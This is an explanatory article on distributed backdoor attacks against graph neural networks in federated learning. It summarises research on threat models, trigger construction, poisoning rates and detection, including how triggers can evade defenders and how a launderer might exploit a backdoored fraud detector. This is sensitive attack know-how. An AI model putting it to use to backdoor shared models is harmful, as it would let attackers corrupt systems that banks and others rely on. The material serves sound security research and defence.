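# Distributed data-poisoning backdoor attacks on graph neural networks and how they are evaluated

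## Graph neural networks, federated learning and backdoors

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a network of connected items, such as the atoms of a molecule or the accounts at a bank. Federated learning lets several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives an answer the attacker chose. In a distributed backdoor attack, the attacker controls several participants in federated training, and each plants its own piece of the trigger in its own data.

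Backdoors in federated GNNs are a fairly recent research subject. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) believed their paper, *More is Better (Mostly)*, was the first work on them, although GNNs, federated learning and backdoors each had a sizeable literature by then.

### What a graph neural network computes

A graph consists of nodes, edges that join pairs of nodes, and usually a list of numbers for each node, called its features. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are chemical bonds, and a feature might record which element an atom is. In a payment network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are transfers.

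A GNN starts from the features and then, round after round, replaces each node's numbers with a mixture of its own and its neighbours'. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, called this message passing and showed that at least eight earlier models were versions of it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, express one round in two steps:

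$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The first function summarises the neighbours' representations, and the second merges that summary with the node's own previous representation. GNN variants differ mostly in these two functions, which also contain the trainable weights.

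In a simple example, four nodes in a line, A–B–C–D, start with the features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and in each round every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. (A real network would also multiply by learned weights and apply a nonlinear function.) After one round, A holds 1 + 2 = 3 and B holds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The second round uses these new numbers, so A becomes 3 + 6 = 9. That 9 includes C's original 3, although no edge joins A to C. In general, after $k$ rounds a node's representation reflects whatever lies within $k$ edges of it.

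Now add one edge, between A and D, and repeat the calculation.

| Node | Feature | Line, round 1 | Line, round 2 | Edge A–D added, round 1 | Edge A–D added, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 22 | 9 | 23 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Sum | 10 | 25 | 65 | 30 | 90 |

After the first round, the new edge has changed only A and D, the nodes it connects. After the second, all four nodes have changed, including B and C, whose own edges are the same as before. In a larger graph, the change would have reached only A, D and their neighbours by this point, and it would spread one edge further with each round. Attackers who plant a small subgraph as a trigger rely on this spread.

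The bottom row of the table is a simple readout, which combines all the node representations into a single representation of the graph, usually by summing, averaging or taking the maximum. Graph classification needs a readout because the model predicts one label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Gilmer and colleagues require the readout to ignore the order of the nodes, since a molecule's atoms have no inherent order and listing them differently should not change the prediction. Node classification, where the model predicts a label for each node, such as whether an account is fraudulent, skips the readout and uses each node's final representation directly. An attack on node classification therefore only has to change the information that reaches one node, while an attack on graph classification has to change the representation of the entire graph.

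How much of a local change survives depends on how each node combines its own number with its neighbours' numbers. Suppose each node takes the average instead of the sum. In the first round, the new edge then moves A from 1.5 to about 2.33 and D from 3.5 to about 2.67. These shifts cancel, so the average over the whole graph stays at 2.5. The exact cancellation is a coincidence of the features chosen here, but averaging also loses information more generally. Xu, Hu and colleagues proved that summing can preserve the full collection of neighbours' values, including repeats, whereas averaging keeps only their proportions and taking the maximum ignores repeats. A network that averages therefore gives the same output for some pairs of different graphs.

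### Training one model on data that nobody shares

Separate organisations hold many useful graphs. A pharmaceutical institute would benefit from other institutes' molecule data, but for commercial reasons none of them will share their own. A bank that trains a fraud detector has only its own customers' transactions. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a service provider that trains one model for a group of financial institutions, each of which has customer graphs that competition and privacy rules prevent it from sharing.

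Banks have particularly good reason to cooperate on detecting money laundering, because launderers often route funds through many accounts at different institutions and no single bank holds the whole graph. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) studied this in Project Aurora, whose first phase ended in 2023, and found that collaborative analysis detected laundering networks more effectively than institutions working alone. The data were synthetic, according to Finextra's *BIS explores use of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*, and a later phase aims at real-world proofs of concept. The payments network Swift has also run trials with 13 banks and ten million test transactions, and one part of them used federated learning, according to Finextra's *Swift and top banks test use of AI and data sharing*. These experiments are evidence of interest among banks more than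 of routine use.

The standard method, federated averaging, comes from researchers at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had phones in mind. In their scheme a central server coordinates the participants, or clients, and training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current model.
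2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data, often with several passes over them.
3. Each client uploads the resulting model weights and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the uploaded models into a new global model, and the next round begins.

With $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, $n$ for the total and $w_{t+1}^k$ for the model that client $k$ returns, the averaging step is

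$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Combining the clients' models is called aggregation. Federated averaging is still the most widely used aggregation rule, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). The two federated GNN papers already named, from 2022 and 2024, use a simpler version that gives every client equal weight.

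Suppose five clients have equal weight and one model parameter is currently 3.0. After training, four clients return it unchanged and the fifth returns 4.0. The new global value is (3.0 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 4.0) / 5 = 3.2, so 0.2 of the fifth client's change of 1.0 survives. If the server weighted clients by their data, the same change would move the parameter by 0.5 if the client had half of all the examples, and by 0.05 if it had a twentieth. Xu and colleagues (2022) give this dilution as one reason to expect backdoors to behave differently in federated training than in ordinary training. However, a malicious client can make its change again in the next round, and the honest clients have no examples of the trigger in their data that would directly counteract it. The server also can't check what data produced an unusual update, because federated learning is designed to keep clients' data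 hidden from it.

Whether averaging the weights of neural networks produces a useful model can depend on whether the networks started from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. Their average was a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but it fitted the full training set considerably better than either model when they had started from the same weights. In federated averaging, every client starts each round from the same global model, and therefore from the same weights.

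A harder problem is that clients' data are rarely alike. Data are independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every example is a separate draw from one common source. Dealing out all the examples at random would give each client a fair sample of the whole, but real clients' data are usually non-IID. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe three ways clients may differ, which are in their labels (hospitals that specialise in different diseases), in their features (phones used to photograph cities or countryside) and in how much data they have. Clients with graph data can also differ in the structure of their graphs, as when one laboratory's molecules are structured differently from another's.

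McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of uneven data by dividing a set of handwritten digits among 100 clients in two ways. With shuffled images, a convolutional network (a standard image model) needed 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when a tenth of the clients took part in each round and each made 20 passes over its data. When the images were sorted by digit first, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits, the same setting took 173 rounds. They considered this evidence of robustness because training still reached the target accuracy. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) found that highly skewed data reduced accuracy by up to 11% on handwritten digits, 51% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 55% on spoken keywords. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because McMahan and colleagues had tested CIFAR-10 only with an even split. *On the Convergence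 of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) then analysed a simpler class of training problems mathematically than neural networks pose, and again found that uneven data slow training down.

Uneven data create a security problem because they can make honest clients look suspicious. A client whose molecules are unlike everyone else's will also return an unusual model, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that outlier-detection methods may struggle to tell such a client from an attacker.

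### What a backdoor is, and what it is not

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first backdoor of this kind to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. The attacker added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and afterwards assigned any image with the patch to that class.

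The same method can be applied to graphs. Suppose a bank in a federation has 200 customer graphs, each labeled "ordinary" or "suspicious", and an attacker controls the bank's data. The attacker takes 20 of the suspicious graphs, inserts the same small subgraph into each and changes their labels to "ordinary". The inserted subgraph is the trigger, "ordinary" is the target label, and the poisoning rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The bank then trains on all 200 graphs and uploads its model, as the other members do.

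Training looks for weights that fit the whole mixture. The 20 altered graphs resemble suspicious ones in every respect except the trigger, so an easy way to fit their new labels is to let the trigger override everything else. The other 180 graphs keep the model accurate when the trigger is absent. In their survey, Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, put the attacker's goal into a pair of equations:

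$$\text{GNN}(x + \Delta) = y_t, \qquad \text{GNN}(x) = y$$

where $x$ is a graph, $\Delta$ the trigger, $y_t$ the target label and $y$ the true label. The second equation is why a backdoor is hard to notice. Anyone who tests the model on untouched data will find roughly the accuracy they expected. Relabelling belongs to the simplest version of the attack. There are also clean-label attacks, in which the attacker plants triggers but leaves the labels alone, and NIST notes that these typically need more poisoned examples.

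Several other attacks get confused with backdoors, and it helps to ask when the attacker intervenes. The table follows NIST's classification.

| Attack | Interferes with training? | Alters the input at test time? | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes, by adding the trigger | Target label for inputs with the trigger, correct labels otherwise |
| Untargeted poisoning | Yes | No | Worse predictions across the board |
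| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | Wrong predictions for a few inputs chosen in advance |
| Adversarial example | No | Yes | A wrong prediction for the altered input |

In untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model useless. The people who run the model usually notice, because they monitor accuracy and it drops. A backdoor attacker instead wants the model to stay good enough that everyone keeps using it.

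Backdoors are harder to distinguish from adversarial examples. To make an adversarial example, an attacker leaves training alone and exploits a weakness already in the model by searching for a small change to an input that causes the trained model to misclassify it. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness during training and only has to add the trigger later. On graphs, the two can look the same in a model's predictions because adding even one edge changes the representations that an honestly trained model computes, as the four-node example showed. A large enough subgraph might change some predictions without any poisoning. Mislabeling a graph that contains the trigger is therefore not enough to establish a backdoor; one would also want to know how a model trained on clean data labels the same graph.

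## What a distributed attacker controls and knows

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, can do and knows, and when the attacker acts. A reported success rate means little without one, because an attack that needs eight cooperating banks poses a different danger from one that needs a single corrupted database. Xu and colleagues (2022) and Yang and colleagues (2024) both study graph classification under similar threat models.

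| | Xu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Target label for triggered graphs, normal accuracy on clean ones | The same |
| Capability | Poison the training graphs of some clients; no influence on the server or on honest clients | Insert a small subgraph anywhere in the training graphs of some clients |
| Knowledge | The malicious clients' data, the number of clients, the model's structure, the aggregation rule and each round's global model | The malicious clients' data and each round's global model |
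| Timing | Every round | Every round |

Most of what the knowledge row lists follows from how federated learning works, since a client has to receive the current model to train it. Neither attacker sees the honest clients' data or the models they upload.

Other researchers assume an attacker with much more or much less knowledge and control. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the attacker see every honest client's update before submitting its own, and know the aggregation rule and its settings. They don't claim that such an attacker is realistic, but reason that a defence that stops it should also stop weaker ones. At the other extreme, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026), in *BadImplant*, study ordinary centralised training with an attacker who can alter a small part of the dataset but knows nothing about the model's architecture, weights or training settings.

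### Two meanings of "centralized"

Xu and colleagues define a distributed backdoor attack (DBA) as one in which at least two malicious clients with the same target label each plant a local trigger. The local triggers combine to form the global trigger. Both papers compare the DBA with a centralized backdoor attack (CBA), but they define the CBA differently. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition and experiments, one malicious client plants the whole global trigger in its data, although their introduction describes all malicious clients doing so. In Yang and colleagues' version, all malicious clients plant the same trigger, though they credit this version to Xu and colleagues.

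Suppose a federation has 20 clients with 100 graphs each, and a malicious client poisons 20% of its graphs.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Poisoned graphs | Malicious share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBA | 8 | 160 | 40% |
| CBA with one malicious client | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| CBA with a shared trigger | 8 | 160 | 40% |

If the DBA beats the one-client CBA, the reason could be the split trigger, but it could equally be that the DBA has eight times as many attackers and eight times as much poisoned data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the difference in data. When they raised the number of clients from 5 to 20 and kept the malicious share in the DBA constant, the CBA's success fell steeply while the DBA's held steady, as one would expect if averaging were simply diluting a lone attacker. They also found that giving all the malicious clients the same local trigger made the attack no stronger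 than giving them different ones.

The shared-trigger CBA is the better control because it keeps the number of attackers fixed, but Yang and colleagues did not match the two attacks exactly. They describe equalising the total number of trigger edges, yet their main results list six edges for the shared trigger and four for each local trigger, at the same share of malicious clients. If anything, this puts the DBA at a disadvantage. Both papers report that the DBA usually does better, but only the comparison by Yang and colleagues gives direct evidence on whether splitting the trigger helps.

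### What a malicious client trains for

In slightly simplified notation, Xu and colleagues write the objective of malicious client $i$ as

$$w^{i*} = \arg\min_{w} \left[ \sum_{j \in D^i_{\text{trigger}}} \ell\big(w(\Phi(x_j, \kappa^i)),\, y_t\big) \;+ \sum_{j \in D^i_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(w(x_j),\, y_j\big) \right]$$

Here $w(x)$ is the prediction of a model with weights $w$ for graph $x$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly that prediction fits a label. The sum over $D^i_{\text{trigger}}$ covers the graphs the attacker chose to poison, none of which belonged to the target class. The function $\Phi$ inserts the trigger into each of them, $\kappa^i$ holds the settings of client $i$'s trigger (such as its size and how densely its nodes connect), and $y_t$ is the target label. The sum over $D^i_{\text{clean}}$ covers the client's remaining graphs with their true labels $y_j$. An honest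 client's objective contains only this clean sum, taken over all its data.

In the earlier example of the bank with 200 graphs, the attacker has given 20 suspicious ones a trigger and the label "ordinary". Suppose the other 80 suspicious and 100 ordinary graphs are untouched, and the model always gives 90% probability to the label it predicts. The usual cross-entropy loss for a graph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label in the data. This loss is 0.11 if the model predicts that label and 2.30 if it predicts the other one.

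| What the model does | Loss on triggered graphs | Loss on clean graphs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trigger and labels accurately | 46 | 19 | 65 |
| Labels every graph "ordinary" | 2 | 195 | 197 |
| Labels triggered graphs "ordinary" and the rest accurately | 2 | 19 | 21 |

The backdoored model has the lowest total. Without the clean graphs, labelling everything "ordinary" would do just as well.

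The malicious client solves an ordinary training problem on altered data, so it can use the same training software as every other client. Its objective does not refer to the server or the other clients, and the attacker relies on enough of the result remaining after averaging.

### Poisoned data or a poisoned model

A data-poisoning attacker changes only the training data, while a model-poisoning attacker interferes with the training procedure or edits the model before uploading it. Early work on federated backdoors concentrated on model poisoning. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced model replacement, in which a malicious participant submits a manipulated model to put a backdoor into the joint model, and described it as significantly more powerful than data poisoning alone. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues,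 2018) studied model poisoning by a single malicious client.

The extra power comes from being able to upload anything. In the earlier example, only 0.2 of one client's change of 1.0 remained after averaging over five clients. If the client multiplies its change by five before uploading, the full 1.0 remains, but the upload is then far from all the others. Aggregation rules such as Krum, which favours updates close to the rest, can detect the inflated weights, so Xu and colleagues chose data poisoning instead.

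Their argument counts against scaling, but not against model poisoning in general. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) describes an attack that repeatedly pulls the malicious model back to within a small distance of the previous global model, so the size of its update reveals little. A more lasting advantage of data poisoning is that it can require less access. Someone who corrupts a bank's records may never need to touch its training software, and the bank may not know that it has become a malicious client.

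The attack by Yang and colleagues is a hard case for this distinction. Each malicious client has a trigger generator, a set of small neural networks that design a trigger for each graph, and in every round it does the following:

1. The generator inserts triggers into the graphs chosen for poisoning.
2. The client trains the current global model on these graphs and its clean ones.
3. The client adjusts the generator so that its triggers work better on the model it has just trained.

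If the server has selected the client, the client uploads the model from step 2 but never the generator. The client trained this model normally, and an honest client with the same dataset would have uploaded much the same one, so the attack is data poisoning by the definition above.

Yet the attacker has to read the global model, run a separate optimisation and rewrite the training data in every round. Someone who corrupted the bank's database once, before training began, could do none of this. The two attackers would also leave different evidence. An inspector who checked the bank's data at the start might find a fixed trigger but would not see the triggers the generator designs in round 50. The term "data poisoning" therefore describes how the upload was produced but doesn't specify what access the attacker needed.

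### How many malicious clients are realistic

The share of malicious clients is the most disputed assumption. The experiments cover a wide range.

| Experiment | Clients | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, main setting | 5 | 2 or 3 | 40% or 60% |
| Xu and colleagues, medium federations | 10 or 20 | 4 to 12 | 40% or 60% |
| Xu and colleagues, large federation | 100 | 5 to 20 | 5% to 20% |
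| Yang and colleagues, default | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, smallest attack | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, images | 20 | up to 8 | up to 40% |

The shares of malicious clients in the main setting are high partly because the datasets are small. Xu and colleagues used two molecular datasets with fewer than 5,000 graphs each, and the local models overfitted badly with more than five clients. A DBA needs at least two malicious clients, which is 40% of five. In their 60% setting, they drop the common assumption that most clients are honest, and justify this by citing earlier work on defences designed for a malicious majority.

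Critics consider such numbers far too high for deployed systems. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) tested poisoning under the conditions of production federated learning. They objected in the abstract of the 2021 version that earlier studies often assumed "impractically high percentages of compromised clients" and so reached somewhat misleading conclusions. However, they focused on untargeted poisoning. A backdoor attacker may need a smaller share of clients because, unlike an untargeted attacker, it does not have to outweigh honest clients on the inputs they train on.

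Later work suggests that an attacker can control a large share of clients cheaply if anyone can sign up. At the prices assumed in *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), taking over 170 existing clients in a federation of 3,400, a 5% share, cost $17,000. Enrolling 179 fake clients alongside 3,400 honest ones gave the same share for $179, and even a 30% share of fake clients cost only $1,458. However, the fake clients were less effective. Under a defence that limits the size of each update, a 5% share of them lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for compromised clients. A 30% share of fake clients lowered it by 17 points.

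*XFED* (2026) tested attacks meant to damage the model in a simulated federation of 10,000 clients, with 1% to 30% of them malicious. Against SignGuard, a defence that looks at the signs of the numbers in each update, the paper's measure of damage rose from 22 with 5% malicious clients to 73 with 20%, which left the model nearly unusable. The share of malicious clients matters a great deal in these experiments, but they don't show what share a real attacker could obtain.

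Xu and colleagues consider cross-silo federated learning, in which the clients are organisations and number between two and about a hundred, so federations of phones may also be the wrong comparison for graphs. One malicious client out of four is 25%, and two of the 13 banks in the Swift trials would be 15%. An attacker would not need to control thousands of devices to reach these large shares.

An attacker could control 20% or 40% of a small federation, but that does not make such shares likely. Banks that train a model together know who the other members are, so an attacker cannot cheaply enrol many fake ones. A distributed attacker would have to corrupt two or more vetted organisations, and neither federated GNN paper estimates how often that might happen. The possibility justifies testing these shares, but not treating the resulting success rates as typical.

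When only a small share of clients is malicious, the results depend heavily on the kind of trigger. Xu and colleagues tested random triggers with 100 clients on TRIANGLES, a synthetic dataset with ten classes. With five malicious clients, between 2% and 7% of triggered graphs received the target label, depending on the GNN, which is less than random guessing would give. With 20, the figure ranged from 2% to 20%. Yang and colleagues, whose triggers adapt to each graph, reported success rates of 67% to 78% with one malicious client out of 40 (out of 20 on their smallest dataset). That client had poisoned a tenth of its graphs, and because it acted alone, the attack was no longer distributed. Yang and colleagues also tested on all graphs, including those already in the target class, so some of the success required no backdoor.

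### Acting every round, acting together and placing the trigger

Xu and colleagues have all the malicious clients poison their data in every round, so that the difference between DBA and CBA shows up sooner. Repeated poisoning also avoids the inflated upload that an attacker with only one chance would need. The assumption that attackers can poison every round is plausible enough in a small federation where every member takes part each time.

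It becomes less plausible when the server selects clients at random. Yang and colleagues draw half of their 40 clients per round, so with eight malicious clients, an average round includes four of them, and about one round in 600 includes none. Rounds without malicious clients can be much more common in very large federations. The *XFED* simulation draws 100 of its 10,000 clients per round. If 1% of all clients were malicious, more than a third of the rounds would include none of them, and the backdoor might fade while honest clients kept training.

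Collusion requires only limited coordination. The malicious clients must agree on a target label beforehand, and someone must know all the local triggers to combine them later, but each client can work alone on its own data during training. If the clients chose different target labels, they would be running separate attacks, each with a smaller share of the average. In the central setting, Khan and colleagues planted several triggers with different target labels in one model, and treat interference between triggers as the main obstacle.

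The attacker must also get the trigger into a graph that the finished model will classify. Yang and colleagues describe malicious clients that add triggers to their own test graphs, but a bank that wants its own customer wrongly classified as ordinary could often just ignore the model. A backdoor is more useful when someone else runs the model. For example, a launderer could arrange transfers to form the trigger before an honest bank checks the account. The launderer can add accounts and transfers but can't erase recorded ones. Xu and colleagues' random triggers replace the existing connections among the chosen nodes, which may mean deleting edges. Khan and colleagues instead attach new nodes and leave the original graph intact, which is closer to what an outsider could do.

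Part of the measured success of a DBA also comes from how much the attacker may change a graph at test time. In the main setting of Xu and colleagues, each local trigger has a fifth as many nodes as an average graph in the dataset. A global trigger that combines three of them can therefore have 60% as many, and the attacker has to rewire a large part of the graph. Yang and colleagues tested random triggers combined in this way and also with a much smaller global trigger. The large version succeeded on 58% to 85% of test graphs, depending on the dataset, and the small one on 40% to 63%.

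### Many contributors to one central graph

The distributed attacks described so far all assume federated training. Many people can also contribute to a single graph, such as a social network, that one organisation stores and trains on, and several of them could each plant a piece of a trigger. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested this. The central attack by Khan and colleagues is not an example either, because a single attacker plants several complete triggers instead of pieces of one.

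The federated results would not automatically carry over to a central dataset, which has no averaging step to dilute a malicious contributor. The attacker's share of the data therefore matters instead of the share of participants. Contributors also don't normally receive the model after every round, and without it they could not keep refitting their triggers as the attacker in Yang and colleagues' work does.

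## Why a trigger in a graph differs from one in an image or a text

Distributed backdoor attacks began with images. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) split a pattern of white pixels among four malicious clients. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the pattern is four horizontal bars near the top left corner, each four pixels wide and one pixel high, with two-pixel gaps between them. Each malicious client paints only one bar onto some of its training images and relabels those images as the digit 2. At test time, the attacker paints all four bars onto an image of the digit 4, and the model classifies it as a 2.

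This design depends on a coordinate system. Three settings describe the pattern: the size of the bars, the gaps between them and their offset from the top left pixel. Every image in the dataset has the same dimensions, so the same settings specify the same pixels in each one. Clients that agree on the settings can work separately and their pieces will still fit together.

Position also affects how well the attack works. When Xie and colleagues moved the pattern to the centre of the image, where the digit is, the backdoor was harder to plant and faded sooner. The attack also did badly with one bar in each corner, possibly because the network examines small patches of the image and could not connect pieces so far apart. In these tests the malicious clients also scaled up their updates, so they were poisoning the model as well as the data. In a table of loan records, the named columns identify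 positions as coordinates do in an image. Three clients each set two columns to unusually high values. When those columns had little influence on the clean model's predictions, the backdoor still worked on 86% of triggered records 20 rounds later, compared with 0% when the model relied on them.

Text has an order and a vocabulary, so a trigger can be a single word. An attacker could add a rare word such as "cobalt" to some of the spam in a filter's training data and label those messages as ordinary mail. The word is the same wherever it appears, and a reader can still tell that the message is spam. Federated training does not prevent backdoors in language models either. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* tested attacks on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Its model-replacement attack reached a 50% success rate with 8 malicious participants, while data poisoning needed 400.

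### A shape instead of a position

A graph has neither a grid nor a reading order, so an instruction to put the trigger on nodes 1 to 4 would mean something different in every graph. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, therefore defined the trigger by its shape. They studied graph classification with ordinary central training, and their method has four steps:

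1. Take $s$ nodes and connect each pair of them independently with probability $p$. The resulting random subgraph, with $p \cdot s(s-1)/2$ edges on average, is the trigger.
2. Pick $s$ nodes at random in the graph to be poisoned (the host graph) and match them at random with the trigger's nodes.
3. Replace the connections among the picked nodes with those of the trigger, and leave all other edges alone.
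4. If it is a training graph, change its label to the target label.

Suppose the host graph is a ring of six accounts, A–B–C–D–E–F and back to A. The attacker sets $s = 3$ and $p = 0.8$ and happens to draw a chain of three nodes as the trigger. The attacker then randomly picks A, B and D to form the chain, with D in the middle. This means adding edges A–D and D–B and deleting A–B, because the two ends of the chain are not connected. Each account's only feature is its degree, the number of edges it has, and in each round every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own.

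| Node | Neighbours before | Neighbours after | Degree before | Degree after | Round 1 before | Round 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, F | D, F | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| B | A, C | C, D | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C | B, D | B, D | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| D | C, E | A, B, C, E | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| E | D, F | D, F | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| F | A, E | A, E | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | | | 12 | 14 | 36 | 50 |

After one round, the trigger has changed five of the six nodes. C and E changed even though they have the same neighbours as before, because one of those neighbours, D, now has a different feature. Zhang and colleagues used degrees as features in all their experiments, so their triggers altered both the graph's structure and its features. In an image, painting a pixel changes only that pixel in the input.

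By default, they gave the trigger a fifth as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset, set $p$ to 0.8 and poisoned 5% of the training graphs. They reasoned that the trigger should be unlike anything in the clean graphs, so that the network would connect it only with the target label. The trigger can't strictly have met this condition on their Bitcoin dataset, where each graph contains one transaction and the transactions linked to it by a flow of bitcoin. The average graph has 11.5 nodes, so the trigger has three, and about 90% of random three-node triggers at this density are a chain or a triangle. Every transaction linked to two or more others is already part of a chain or a triangle. The attack still succeeded on 78% of the test graphs.

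The network may be learning to recognize a dense patch of connections rather than an exact shape. On Twitter graphs, which show a user with followers and followed accounts, Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger for every graph instead of reusing one, and the success rate fell only from 82% to 81%. They suggest that the random triggers were structurally similar and perhaps identical in shape. Similarity is the more likely explanation, since 13 nodes with about 62 edges can form millions of different shapes. The triggers were all unusually dense, and other results are consistent with the network detecting that density. A sparser trigger worked less well when the Twitter graphs had the same density as the trigger than when the graphs were slightly denser or sparser.

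Although a graph has no coordinates, the choice of nodes for the trigger can matter. On Twitter, the attack succeeded on 82% of graphs when the attacker placed the trigger on random nodes, 68% with the most connected nodes, and 28% with a tightly connected group. Such a group already resembles the trigger, so replacing its edges probably changed little. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, a dataset of researchers and their collaborators, all the ways of choosing nodes worked about equally well.

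The lack of coordinates also changes how a distributed attacker makes the pieces of a trigger. Xie and colleagues cut up a complete image pattern, whereas Xu, Koffas and Picek (2022) generate the local triggers first and then combine them. In *Exploring Backdoors in Federated Graph Neural Networks*, a set of slides on the experiments in *More is Better (Mostly)*, they explain that dividing a graph into subgraphs is NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly). That seems too strong as a general reason, because dividing a trigger's edges among the clients is easy. The problem becomes hard only if the pieces must meet further conditions, such as having prescribed shapes.

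### Graphs of different sizes

Image classifiers usually receive images of one fixed size, whereas a dataset of graphs may contain some with ten nodes and some with hundreds. Zhang and colleagues set the trigger's size from the average graph size in the dataset, which gives 13 nodes for the Twitter dataset. That is 65% of the nodes in a graph of 20 accounts and 6.5% in a graph of 200. If a graph has fewer nodes than the trigger, they replace the entire graph with the trigger.

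Zhang and colleagues also tested a model trained on clean data on graphs with triggers added, to measure how much inserting the trigger alone changes predictions. Each percentage below is the share of test graphs from other classes that a model assigned to the target label.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nodes per graph | 11.5 | 63.1 | 73.5 |
| Nodes in the trigger | 3 | 13 | 15 |
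| Clean model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Clean model, trigger added | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Backdoored model, trigger added | 78% | 82% | 75% |

On Twitter, poisoning the training data raised the share of triggered graphs classified as the target label from 24% to 82%, so the backdoor accounted for most of the attack's success. On COLLAB, a model trained on clean data already assigned the target label to over half the triggered graphs. Zhang and colleagues explain that the trigger makes the clean model less accurate, and that the model tends to misclassify COLLAB graphs as the target label because that class has the most training graphs. The 75% success rate on COLLAB is therefore much weaker evidence of the backdoor's effect than the 82% on Twitter.

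### What a person or a program can notice

A trigger is harder to see in a graph than in an image. Anyone can see that a 4 with four white bars in the corner of the image is still a 4. But an average Twitter graph in these experiments has 63 accounts and roughly 1,000 connections, and no reader could tell at a glance that someone had rewired 13 of the accounts.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the most obvious trigger, in which every node connects to every other, because a program can search for suspicious structure. They tested their random triggers against a program that looks for the densest part of a graph, and even gave it the number of nodes to look for. It found the trigger in 13% of the Bitcoin graphs, 5% of the Twitter graphs and 2% of the COLLAB graphs.

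Making a trigger blend in can make it less effective. Zhang and colleagues also generated triggers with two standard models of real-world networks, which produce features such as a few highly connected hubs. These triggers looked more like ordinary parts of a graph but worked less well than purely random ones. Much of the later research on central attacks aims for triggers that the neural network learns easily and that nobody notices.

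### Generated triggers, and triggers that resemble the data

The Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA, 2021) replaced the random subgraph with one that a neural network generates for each input. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, GTA trains a model and this trigger generator together, much like the federated attack with trigger generators described earlier. GTA can also attack node classification, where the goal is to make the model assign the target label to every node the trigger can influence through message passing.

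The later attacks described here focus on node classification, in which the attacker usually attaches a few new nodes to an existing one. Generated triggers work much better than random ones in this setting. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, attached three-node triggers to 40 nodes of PubMed, a network of medical papers. Random subgraphs succeeded on 30% to 32% of test nodes, while GTA's generated triggers succeeded on 87%.

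However, GTA's triggers are conspicuous. Connected nodes in such a network tend to have similar features, and GTA's new nodes often differ from the node they attach to. A defender can break the trigger by deleting edges between dissimilar nodes. UGBA, a 2023 attack, added the requirement that the trigger's features point in nearly the same direction as those of the attacked node. Zhang and Dai observe that this does not limit the features' magnitude. The feature lists (1, 2) and (100, 200) point in the same direction and so pass a similarity test, although the second may be far outside the range of the real data.

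They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on the poisoned graph and discarded the 3% of samples it reconstructed worst. The success rates of GTA and UGBA fell to zero, while accuracy on clean nodes hardly changed. Zhang and Dai argue that such outliers arise naturally in training because the victim model memorises extreme inputs more easily, so a generator trained only to make the attack succeed will come to produce them.

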